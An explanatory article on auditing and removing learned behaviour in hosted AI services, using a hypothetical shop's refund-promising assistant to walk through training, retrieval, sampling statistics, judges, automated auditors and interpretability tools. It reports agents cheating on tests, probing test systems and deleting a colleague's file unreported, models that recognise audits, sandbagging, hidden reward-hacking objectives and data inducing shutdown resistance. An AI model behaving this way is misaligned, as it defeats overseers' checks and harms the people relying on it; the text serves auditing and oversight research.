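# Auditing and deleting behaviour encoded in vendor-hosted model weights or embedding indexes

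## What a hosted AI service stores, where, and who can reach it

Auditing a learned behaviour means establishing what an AI system regularly does in response to a certain kind of input, and where that tendency comes from. Deleting it means removing the tendency, or the data behind it, from the system. Both are difficult with a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's machines and which customers reach through an interface. ChatGPT and Claude are examples, and many firms run customer service or document search on the same vendors' models. A customer who objects to an answer cannot look inside the system for the rule that produced it, because they have no access to those machines and because in most cases no such rule exists in readable form.

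A hypothetical online shop refunds purchases only within 30 days. It uses 10,000 old customer support chats to fine-tune a hosted model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 50 of the chats, staff granted a refund that the policy forbade. The shop also loads the same chats into the vendor's embedding index, a searchable store from which the assistant can fetch similar past cases while it answers. After the launch, the assistant promises refunds for purchases made two months ago. The shop wants this to stop, and the cause may be in the model, the index or both.

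### How training spreads what a model learns

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "Harry", which a model might continue with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that are set during training. Current models have billions of weights.

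Training repeats a single step many times. The software runs the model on a few examples and measures how improbable the model made the text that actually followed. For each weight it then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have done better, and it shifts the weight a little in that direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

When fine-tuning reaches one of the 50 forbidden refunds, this step might change one weight from 0.41270 to 0.41268 and make similar changes to millions of others. The next chat, perhaps about a lost parcel, changes the same weights again. The slope also depends on the values of all the weights at that moment, so the refund chat slightly alters every later change. The final weights don't show which chat contributed what, and nobody can work out the 50 chats' share by subtraction.

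If the shop's refund limit were set in ordinary software, a programmer could find the line that sets it, compare it with last month's version, see that someone had changed 30 to 90, and change it back. Comparing two versions of a model yields millions of tiny numerical differences, none of them labelled "refunds". Lemley and Cooper draw the same contrast with a text file, where one can point to the particular 1s and 0s that make up the file. They add that even the people who build and train models typically do not know the equivalent for a model, so vendors are not concealing it.

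A language model may be able to retrieve the same fact through more than one set of layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied two models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which pass their input through 32 and 36 layers respectively. For each model they chose 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In some layers they replaced the internal values for "Angela Merkel" with those for another person, and they searched for a set of layers that was enough to produce "German" and from which none could be dropped. These sets had about six members on average in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial step that turns words into numbers. In about 80% of cases they also found a different set that produced the same answer. The search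 was not exhaustive, so there may be more, and it is unclear whether the models use these alternative routes in normal operation. Anyone who disables one route to a fact therefore has reason to check for others.

### Embeddings and nearest-neighbour search

An embedding index stores its contents as separate entries. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together; in the words of OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, "small distances suggest high relatedness". Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return a kettle after 60 days?", and the embedding of the question is (0.80, 0.60). The index holds three chats:

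| Stored chat | Embedding | Similarity to the question | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff refund a toaster on day 75 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Staff explain that refunds end after 30 days | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Customer asks where a parcel is | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 | 1.41 |

The similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, so for the toaster chat it is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96. Every list here has length 1, meaning the squares of its numbers add up to 1. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* describes the same property for OpenAI's embeddings. For such lists, the distance equals the square root of (2 − 2 × similarity), so the most similar entry is always the nearest.

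If the system fetches only the nearest chat, it copies the toaster refund into the text that the model receives, and the model writes its answer using text that includes a precedent for a forbidden refund. Without that entry, the chat about the 30-day limit would come first. The pair (0.60, 0.80) is no more readable than a weight, but it belongs to one identifiable chat, so deletion is much easier than in the model. Deletion is somewhat harder in large indexes, because many of them search by following links between neighbouring entries, and some only mark an entry as deleted while its contents remain.

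### The layers of a hosted service

A question typed into the shop's assistant passes through several components before a reply appears, and most of them could cause the refund promise or block it. The fine-tuned part may be a full set of altered weights or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the vendor adds to an unchanged base model. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the service places before every conversation. Some assistants also keep a memory, short notes about a returning user. An output filter checks the finished reply and can withhold it. The usual division of control looks like this:

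| Layer | In the shop's case | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | General language and manners, learned before the shop became a customer | Vendor | Vendor |
| Fine-tuned weights or adapter | The combined effect of the 10,000 chats | Vendor; the shop sees only the chats and the answers | Vendor; the shop can order new training or delete the tuned model |
| System prompt | "Follow the refund policy" | Shop and vendor; the vendor alone for text it adds itself | The author of each part |
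| Retrieved documents | The 10,000 chats in the index | Shop and vendor; customers only where an answer quotes them | Shop, through the vendor's interface; vendor |
| Stored user memory | "Was promised a refund in May" | The operator of the memory; the customer if the product displays it | The operator; the customer if the product offers controls |
| Output filter | A rule that stops replies promising late refunds | Whoever runs it, shop or vendor | Whoever runs it |

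The shop thus has much more control over the data it uploaded than over what the model learned from it. OpenAI's data retention table lists uploaded files, vector stores (its name for embedding indexes) and fine-tuning jobs separately, and the company keeps each until the customer deletes it. Deleting a training file therefore may not delete the index entries or the tuned model. OpenAI keeps no lasting copy of data sent to its embeddings endpoint, apart from logs held for 30 days, so a customer that stores the embeddings in its own database controls that index. The option to retrain is less certain, because OpenAI told developers in May 2026 that the availability of its self-serve fine-tuning was changing.

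Conversation history, memory and training are separate too. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a Temporary Chat in ChatGPT stays out of all three, and the company does not by default train its models on what business customers send or receive. Under such terms, the shop's chats would change its own tuned model but not the base weights. The base weights may still contribute to the problem, since a model that generally tends to please customers could promise a late refund without having been trained on any of the shop's chats.

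### A record, a fact and a behaviour

A request to "delete" something can refer to a training record, a fact the model can state, or a behaviour. In the shop's case, the record might be the chat in which an employee refunded a toaster on day 75. The fact might be that this customer got her money back. The behaviour is promising late refunds to anyone who asks. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) separates records from facts by noting that a model that reproduces the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised text, while knowing that Paris is the capital does not depend on any one wording.

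Deleting the record may not stop the model from reproducing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could complete word for word when given the first. They removed those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch, but the new models still completed about 40% of them. Much of this came from near-copies and shorter fragments that the removal had missed, and some passages were predictable, such as runs of counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. The result is better evidence of how hard it is to find every record containing a given text than of models retaining deleted text. The shop has this problem when customers quote an old chat in a later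 complaint.

The gap is wider for facts and behaviours, because models generalise. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may generate a particular telephone number after its developer has removed every record containing it, because the model has learned from other numbers what telephone numbers look like. Likewise, the shop could remove the 50 chats, retrain, and find that the model still makes the promises, because staff apologise and offer some kind of compensation in many of the other 9,950 chats.

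A behaviour may also come from records in which no reader would notice it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 fine-tuning sets that read like ordinary training data but induce an unrelated behaviour, such as resistance to being shut down. When asked to predict a behaviour that each of 64 sets of varying difficulty would induce, machine-learning researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model reached 86% on the same sets. Reading the chats is therefore a weak test of what a model will learn from them, although these sets came from a search for surprising cases and do not show how often ordinary business data has such effects. What a model learns from an example also depends on the rest of the training set. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke,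 Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a few odd examples can have little effect alone and a strong one among many normal examples.

Deletion can also fail in the opposite way. An output filter that blocks every late refund promise stops customers from seeing the behaviour, but the chats remain in the index and their effect remains in the weights. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression, as opposed to removal. The two are harder to tell apart when a method alters the weights. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of techniques for making language models forget, reports evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it. Whether that matters depends on who is complaining. The customer with the toaster may want every trace of her chat erased and not care about refund policy, while the shop wants the promises to end and may need to keep the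 chat for its accounts.

### The ladder of access

What an investigator can establish depends on how much of the system they can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the kinds of access that outside experts could have when testing models for dangerous abilities. Most of these apply equally to refunds.

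With query access, the lowest level of access, an investigator sends inputs and reads the text that comes back. This can prove that the assistant promises late refunds, but not that it never does, because no one can try every way of asking.

The next level of access includes log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose the tuned model answers "Yes" to the question about the kettle with a probability of 0.02. Someone who reads only text would see that answer about once in 50 attempts. Someone with log-probabilities would see −3.91, the natural logarithm of 0.02, after a single query. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use these numbers to work out a model's size and parts of its design, which gives vendors a reason to withhold them.

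Access to the model before and after a change adds evidence about what caused a behaviour. If the untuned model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001 for the same question, fine-tuning has raised it twentyfold, and the shop's chats are the most likely cause. This comparison is possible only if the vendor keeps the earlier version available, ideally as a dated snapshot that it promises not to change.

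The highest level is internal access, which covers the weights, the intermediate values that the network computes for each input, and the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because a person may have either the weights or the data without the other. It describes third-party access of either kind as highly limited and, in practice, up to the developer.

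*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) examines an imagined incident from three positions. A financial firm's assistant, running on another company's model, starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its logs, prompts and retrieved documents, and can replay conversations, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether corrupted fine-tuning data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator has only inputs and outputs unless the others cooperate, so its conclusion is less certain.

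The party with the most access to a system may still lack knowledge that others have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a developer's own teams have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers see behaviour that controlled tests may never reveal. In the shop's case, the vendor holds the weights, the index and all 10,000 chats, but only the shop knows its refund policy well enough to identify the 50 chats that broke it.

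## Looking for a behaviour by sending queries

Anyone with an ordinary account can audit a hosted assistant to some extent by sending it questions. The auditor defines the behaviour, chooses inputs, sends each one at least once, and counts the answers that show the behaviour. The count gives an estimate of how common the behaviour is, with a margin of error.

### Defining the behaviour and choosing the inputs

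"Promises late refunds" is too vague for an auditor to count the replies that match it. Sixty days after a purchase, the assistant might offer store credit or say that it will ask a manager, and a customer with a faulty kettle may have a legal right to a refund anyway. A workable definition would be "the reply tells the customer they will get money back for a purchase made more than 30 days ago, when no exception applies". The auditor should settle this wording before reading any replies, because it is easy to classify borderline ones the way one hoped to.

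An audit that reports a rate should also state its denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models as agents on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the agents passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The difference is 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of the passes, and either could be reported as the cheating rate. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, but they used different models and detection methods.

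The shop can draw its test questions at random from last month's customer messages, but a customer or journalist has to invent them. Asking each question in a new conversation, on an account with no stored memory, prevents one answer from influencing the next. The same question can bring a refusal on one run and a refund on another, so it is worth repeating.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose each answer contains a late refund promise with probability p. An answer lacks one with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers all lack one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

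1 − (1 − p)^n

If the assistant makes the promise in 0.5% of answers and the shop sends 300 questions, the chance that none of the answers contains it is 0.995^300, or about 22%. To bring that chance below 5%, the shop needs to send about 600 questions.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a clean run. The auditor solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean answers, the shop can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate fewer than one audit in twenty would come back clean.

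| Queries, all clean | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 0.5% behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | less than one in a million |

When the behaviour does appear, in k answers out of n, the estimate is k/n with an interval around it. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use the Wilson interval for proportions, which behaves sensibly even when k is small. Writing r for k/n and taking z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

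(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often five models attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the count for GPT-5.4 as 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The formula gives an interval of 11.3% to 17.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, which is within that range, so the order of the two models may be due to chance.

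This assumes independent queries drawn from the inputs that matter. If the shop writes 30 questions and sends each ten times, it has 300 answers but only 30 different inputs. If none of the answers contains the promise, the shop can bound the promise's average rate on those 30 questions at about 1%. But if the promise depends mainly on how the customer words the request, the effective sample size is closer to 30, and up to a tenth of all wordings could still trigger it.

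A rare trigger is harder to detect. Suppose the assistant promises a refund whenever a customer mentions a certain supervisor, whose name appears in several of the 50 bad chats, and one message in 10,000 mentions her. A random sample of 300 messages has about a 3% chance of including the name. The bound is still correct, because the rate over ordinary messages is 0.01%, but it won't help the shop once the name circulates on a discount forum and the people asking are no longer a random sample. Sending more queries of the same kind helps very little, and an auditor who writes the questions by hand may never include the name.

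### Grading the answers

Auditors can read three hundred answers themselves. For tens of thousands, they usually have another language model, known as a judge, read the answers by following written instructions. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, warns that a detailed judging prompt does not by itself make a judge reliable. It uses code for questions that program records can settle. In the shop's case, code can check whether the assistant issued a refund and how old the order was, so only the wording of promises needs a judge.

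Judges do worst when the behaviour is loosely defined. In *ATOD* (2026), a test of agents that carry out tasks in conversation, one author checked 2,880 judge decisions by hand and agreed with 94.0% of them, but agreement dropped to 81.6% on whether an agent's unrequested help was beneficial. Similarly, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a judge highly effective in unambiguous cases of agents cheating at programming tasks.

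An accuracy in the nineties can still ruin the estimate of a rare behaviour. Suppose the true rate of late refund promises is 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of innocent answers. It will flag 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5%, or about 2.4% of all answers, nearly five times the true rate, and four flags in five will be false alarms. An auditor who knows both error rates can work backwards:

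true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the rate were 2.4% instead of 2%, the same number of flags would be consistent with almost no promises. It is safer for a person to read every flagged answer, which means reading about seven in a sample of 300.

Missed cases are harder to deal with because they are among the answers nobody reads. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript review reported, but still warned of false negatives. UK AISI tested its automated monitor on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand, and treats its published rates as lower bounds. If the shop's judge misses a fifth of the promises, the upper limit on their rate after 300 clean answers rises from 1% to 1.25%.

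### Automated auditors

Automated auditors use a language model to conduct the conversation, so they can follow up on a promising answer in a way that a fixed list of questions cannot. The best-known is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025 and tried on 14 models with 111 starting scenarios. A person writes a short "seed instruction", which for the shop might be: "Pose as a friendly customer with a 60-day-old kettle, and raise the refund only late in the conversation." The auditor model then writes the messages to the tested model, called the target, and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, this continued for up to 30 turns. The auditor can normally go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge then scores the transcript on qualities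 such as deception.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seed instructions to 181. With two auditor models and three judges, this produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each target. Anthropic cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly produce the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A Petri score is therefore not an estimate of p, and neither is the share of bad transcripts found by searching for them. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, Petri ran 106 scenarios three times per model, and an investigating agent received only the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre conduct. Selecting transcripts this way is sensible for finding clues, but it does not measure how often a behaviour occurs.

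The extra effort uncovers more concerning behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor continue for 235 turns over several branches and kept the worst branch of each audit. Counting only branches that stayed close to the seed instruction, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average score for concerning behaviour of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for a single ordinary audit. A sensible shop would use both methods, with an automated auditor to find wordings that lead to a late refund and a random sample of real questions to estimate how often customers receive one.

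Petri's judges share the weaknesses of other judges and have a few more. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges' scores with their own labels for 65 transcripts, a judge that scored one quality at a time matched the labels better than one that scored all of them together. They checked only the scores for whether the target had mentioned being tested, so the comparison doesn't validate the scores for concerning behaviour. Judges sometimes refuse to score a transcript. The evidence available to them also varies, since some vendors expose a model's full reasoning and others only a summary or nothing.

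### Models that recognise a test

A refund audit loses much of its value if the assistant follows the policy only when the customer looks like an auditor. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which some models voiced suspicion of a test in 17–21% of cases. They also cite the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in 2026, as evidence that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. Counting voiced suspicions therefore gives a lower bound on how often models suspect a test.

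To get closer to an upper bound on how often a target notices an audit, researchers show it a transcript of an audit and one of real use, and ask which looks more realistic. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so a model that can't tell them apart would score 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues found rates of 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. In a similar set-up, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 66% and the much stronger Opus 4.7 scored 3%, which suggests that more capable models are better at recognising audits. However, picking out an audit when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, and a model that notices may not act on it.

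Auditors can make their tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code, which raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of Petri in May 2026, when it handed development to the non-profit Meridian Labs. This version has an add-on that runs the target inside the real software around it. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead had a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's messages before it was sent. This raised the win rate to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 but only to 6% for GPT-5.5. The method also gives the audited model some influence over its own audit.

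The effect of recognition on the results is less clear. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits, concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests but often went along with similar harm when it arrived gradually as part of routine work. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often models cheated. With Petri 2.0, models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative once the scenarios became more realistic, but Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and concluded that some models had missed the opportunities, which now came later and among mundane details. Making a test more realistic also changes it in other ways, so a change in bad behaviour cannot be attributed to recognition alone.

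The shop can make its queries look like normal use more easily than most auditors can, because its questions are short and ordinary and it can replay real customer messages through the channel customers use. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work at OpenAI that regenerated replies within real past conversations. Models treated these conversations as possible tests about as rarely as they did in normal use.

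### Comparing vendors from outside

Most customers will not run thousands of queries on every model they might buy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, offers comparable figures that don't come from the vendors. One of its 17 benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

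| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but differences between neighbouring places could be. Faisal gives the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, and that figure is also uncertain. Results on one behaviour also do not carry over to another. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

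Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the 25 scenarios resemble their own use. The company pays for the public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, and it sells private evaluations to AI developers. The larger limitation for the shop is that the tracker tests general models. A low cheating rate would be some reason for confidence in the base model, but the shop has since trained that model on 50 forbidden refunds.

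### Finding the responsible layer from outside

To decide what to fix, the shop has to know whether the promises come from the index, the tuned weights, the prompt or the base model. Its best method is to change one component at a time while sending the same questions. Suppose it sends the same 300 questions to four versions of the assistant and counts the late refund promises:

| | Retrieval on | Retrieval off |
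|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 24 (8%) | 9 (3%) |
| Base model | 6 (2%) | 1 (0.3%) |

Switching retrieval off in the tuned model lowers the rate by 5 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. In the base model, the same switch lowers the rate by only 1.7 points. The old chats evidently have more influence on a model that has also trained on them, so no single share of the 8% can be attributed to the index. Cleaning only the index would leave a rate of 3%, and cleaning only the weights would leave 2%.

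Switching off the index and the tuned weights separately could mislead the shop. If each were enough on its own to produce the full 8%, switching off either one would change nothing, and the shop would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible. Switching off retrieval also removes useful text, including the chat that explains the 30-day limit, so the rate might rise and hide the harm that the toaster chat was doing. Replacing the 50 bad chats with harmless ones of similar length is a cleaner test, and the shop can do it because it controls what it uploads.

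The shop learns less from changing the system prompt. Kouremetis ran the same tasks with an instruction not to cheat, and again with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system itself. The instruction seemed to make four models cheat more often, though each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so a single run changes its rate by more than 4 percentage points. If a strict prompt stopped the refund promises, the shop would likewise learn that a prompt can suppress the tendency, but not where the tendency comes from.

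The vendor can make any of these comparisons impossible. It may withdraw the base model, add a prompt that the shop never sees, or run a filter that blocks the same promises in all four versions, so that they look equally clean. Even a clear result identifies only a component. Finding the training examples responsible requires the weights or the training data.

The shop's customers have none of these switches. They can reword their questions or ask the assistant why it promised the refund, but its explanation is weak evidence. When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

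## Inspecting with access to weights and training data

Queries showed that part of the shop's problem came from its tuned weights. Finding the chats that caused it, or a rare trigger such as the supervisor's name, usually requires access to the training data, the weights or both.

### Searching the training data

In the simplest search, the auditor enters one of the model's answers and gets back the passages in it that also occur in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of that name that searches trillions of training tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow. Each step of a search rules out half of the remaining list, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the procedure. For each word in the answer, the tool finds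 the longest run of tokens that starts there and also occurs in the training data. It then trims runs that break off inside a word and drops any that lie within a longer one. For a short biography of Celine Dion, the remaining passages included "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

A match proves that the words were in the data, but the model may have learned them elsewhere, and a stock phrase will match thousands of chats. The absence of a match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming variables, and each changed name split a matching passage in two. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how near the top it ranked the true source. The shop would have the same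 trouble when the assistant writes "kettle" where its staff had written "toaster". The shop can search its own 10,000 chats without anyone's permission, but only the vendor can search the base model's training data.

Influence functions need the weights as well as the data. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developer retrained the model without a given example, and they return a ranking of the training examples. A simplified version of the calculation uses the same slopes as training. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the slopes of its error are (2, 1) for the kettle promise, (3, 1) for the toaster chat and (−1, 2) for the chat about a parcel. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding them up gives

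- toaster chat: 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7
- parcel chat: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0

With a step size of 0.01, one training step on the toaster chat lowers the error on the kettle promise by about 0.07, which makes the promise more likely. A step on the parcel chat leaves that error almost unchanged. Full influence functions also correct for how the remaining examples would have shifted the weights if the chat had been missing.

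*Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a high rank can still mislead, because an example may score highly for sharing some other feature with the query. With the kettle promise as the query, a harmless chat about descaling kettles could rank highly. To test the method, the researchers train one model with a group of examples that carry a certain property and another without them, confirm that the property comes from that group, and then check whether influence functions identify those examples. The shop can make the same comparison between models by ordering a second fine-tuning run without the 50 chats, if the vendor still offers fine-tuning.

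In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards a text it has generated, and slightly away from it, and measure how much each change affects its error on every training example. The method outperformed earlier ones on measures of influence, although they still call the problem fundamental and open. Different methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports the desired claim. If the vendor runs the analysis, the shop should therefore ask for the results of every method the vendor tried.

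### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, whether a certain piece of information is present. To build one, the auditor might run 1,000 customer messages through the shop's model, half of them about purchases more than 30 days old, and record the activations at one layer. A standard fitting procedure then chooses the numbers in

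score = (b₁ × activation 1) + (b₂ × activation 2) + … + constant

so that the score is positive for old purchases and negative for recent ones. If the probe is right about 95% of new messages, the activations contain information about the age of the purchase. This would make it less likely that the assistant promises late refunds because it has misread the date.

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information when it answers. A probe may also fail because it is too simple or examines the wrong layer. Hochman and colleagues found that models can retrieve the same fact by several routes, which is a reason to try more than one probe. A failed probe can still be informative. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) take the example of a model that may adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If no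 classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user was speaking, that would be stronger evidence against such pandering than a set of answers that showed no sign of it.

A probe can only test for something the auditor has already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest new things to test for. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. The auditor puts in activations and gets back a list such as "refunds, 0.8; apologies, 0.5". However, the names are interpretations, and the lists are long and noisy. *AuditBench* extracted the 50 strongest features at each token and had to discard the positions where those features had no common theme.

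Auditors can also steer a model by altering its activations. They compute the average difference between the activations for honest and dishonest answers, add it to the activations while the model runs, and compare the new answers with the old ones. In *AuditBench*, steered models often generated false confessions of faults, which misled the investigation.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

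The shop has already compared the answers of the base and tuned models. With internal access, an auditor can also feed the same text to both models and subtract one's activations from the other's. This gives a list of differences for each token, which other tools can translate into words. *AuditBench* cites experiments by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an AI agent given such differences inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompting.

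The shop could still learn very little from this. All 10,000 chats are about customer service and only 50 contain a forbidden refund, so the largest difference between the two models will probably concern customer service. Comparing the tuned model with one tuned on only the other 9,950 chats would be more useful. Training runs also differ by chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the auditor would need several models of each kind to know which differences come from the 50 chats.

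Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. *AuditBench* warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely, as it might during the base model's much longer training.

### Fine-tuning to bring out what a model withholds

Developers often train a model not to display an ability it picked up from the internet. Casper and colleagues point out that further fine-tuning on a small number of examples can bring the ability back. Auditors can therefore test for such an ability by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few examples of the behaviour and then questioning the copy as usual.

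Suppose the vendor trains the shop's assistant to stop promising late refunds, and an auditor wants to know whether the tendency is still in the weights. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the assistant on ten chats containing such promises, and the copy then makes them in 40% of its answers. This result alone is ambiguous, because the ten chats may have taught the behaviour from scratch. The auditor should therefore fine-tune a base model that never saw the shop's data on the same ten chats. If the base model makes the promise in only 5% of its answers, the assistant had probably retained something. If the base model also reaches 40%, the test provides no evidence that the assistant had retained the tendency.

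### The 2025 auditing game and its successors

These methods are difficult to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows what they ought to find. An auditing game avoids this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to identify it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means seeking a high training score in ways that defeat the score's purpose. They also trained it to conceal this objective when questioned. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

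The game also introduced a questioning technique that *AuditBench* later adopted, in which the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In another technique from the game, the model continues plain text without chat formatting. Both may reveal information that a model has learned to withhold when it answers as the assistant.

Four teams and one model are too few to show which tools work best, and participants can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents investigating the same model. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran a game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and query access alone was not enough to identify them.

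*AuditBench*, published in 2026, extended the approach to 56 models, made by training Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The training used either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Each resulting model was then trained not to confess, in a weaker and a stronger version. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each attempt it could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

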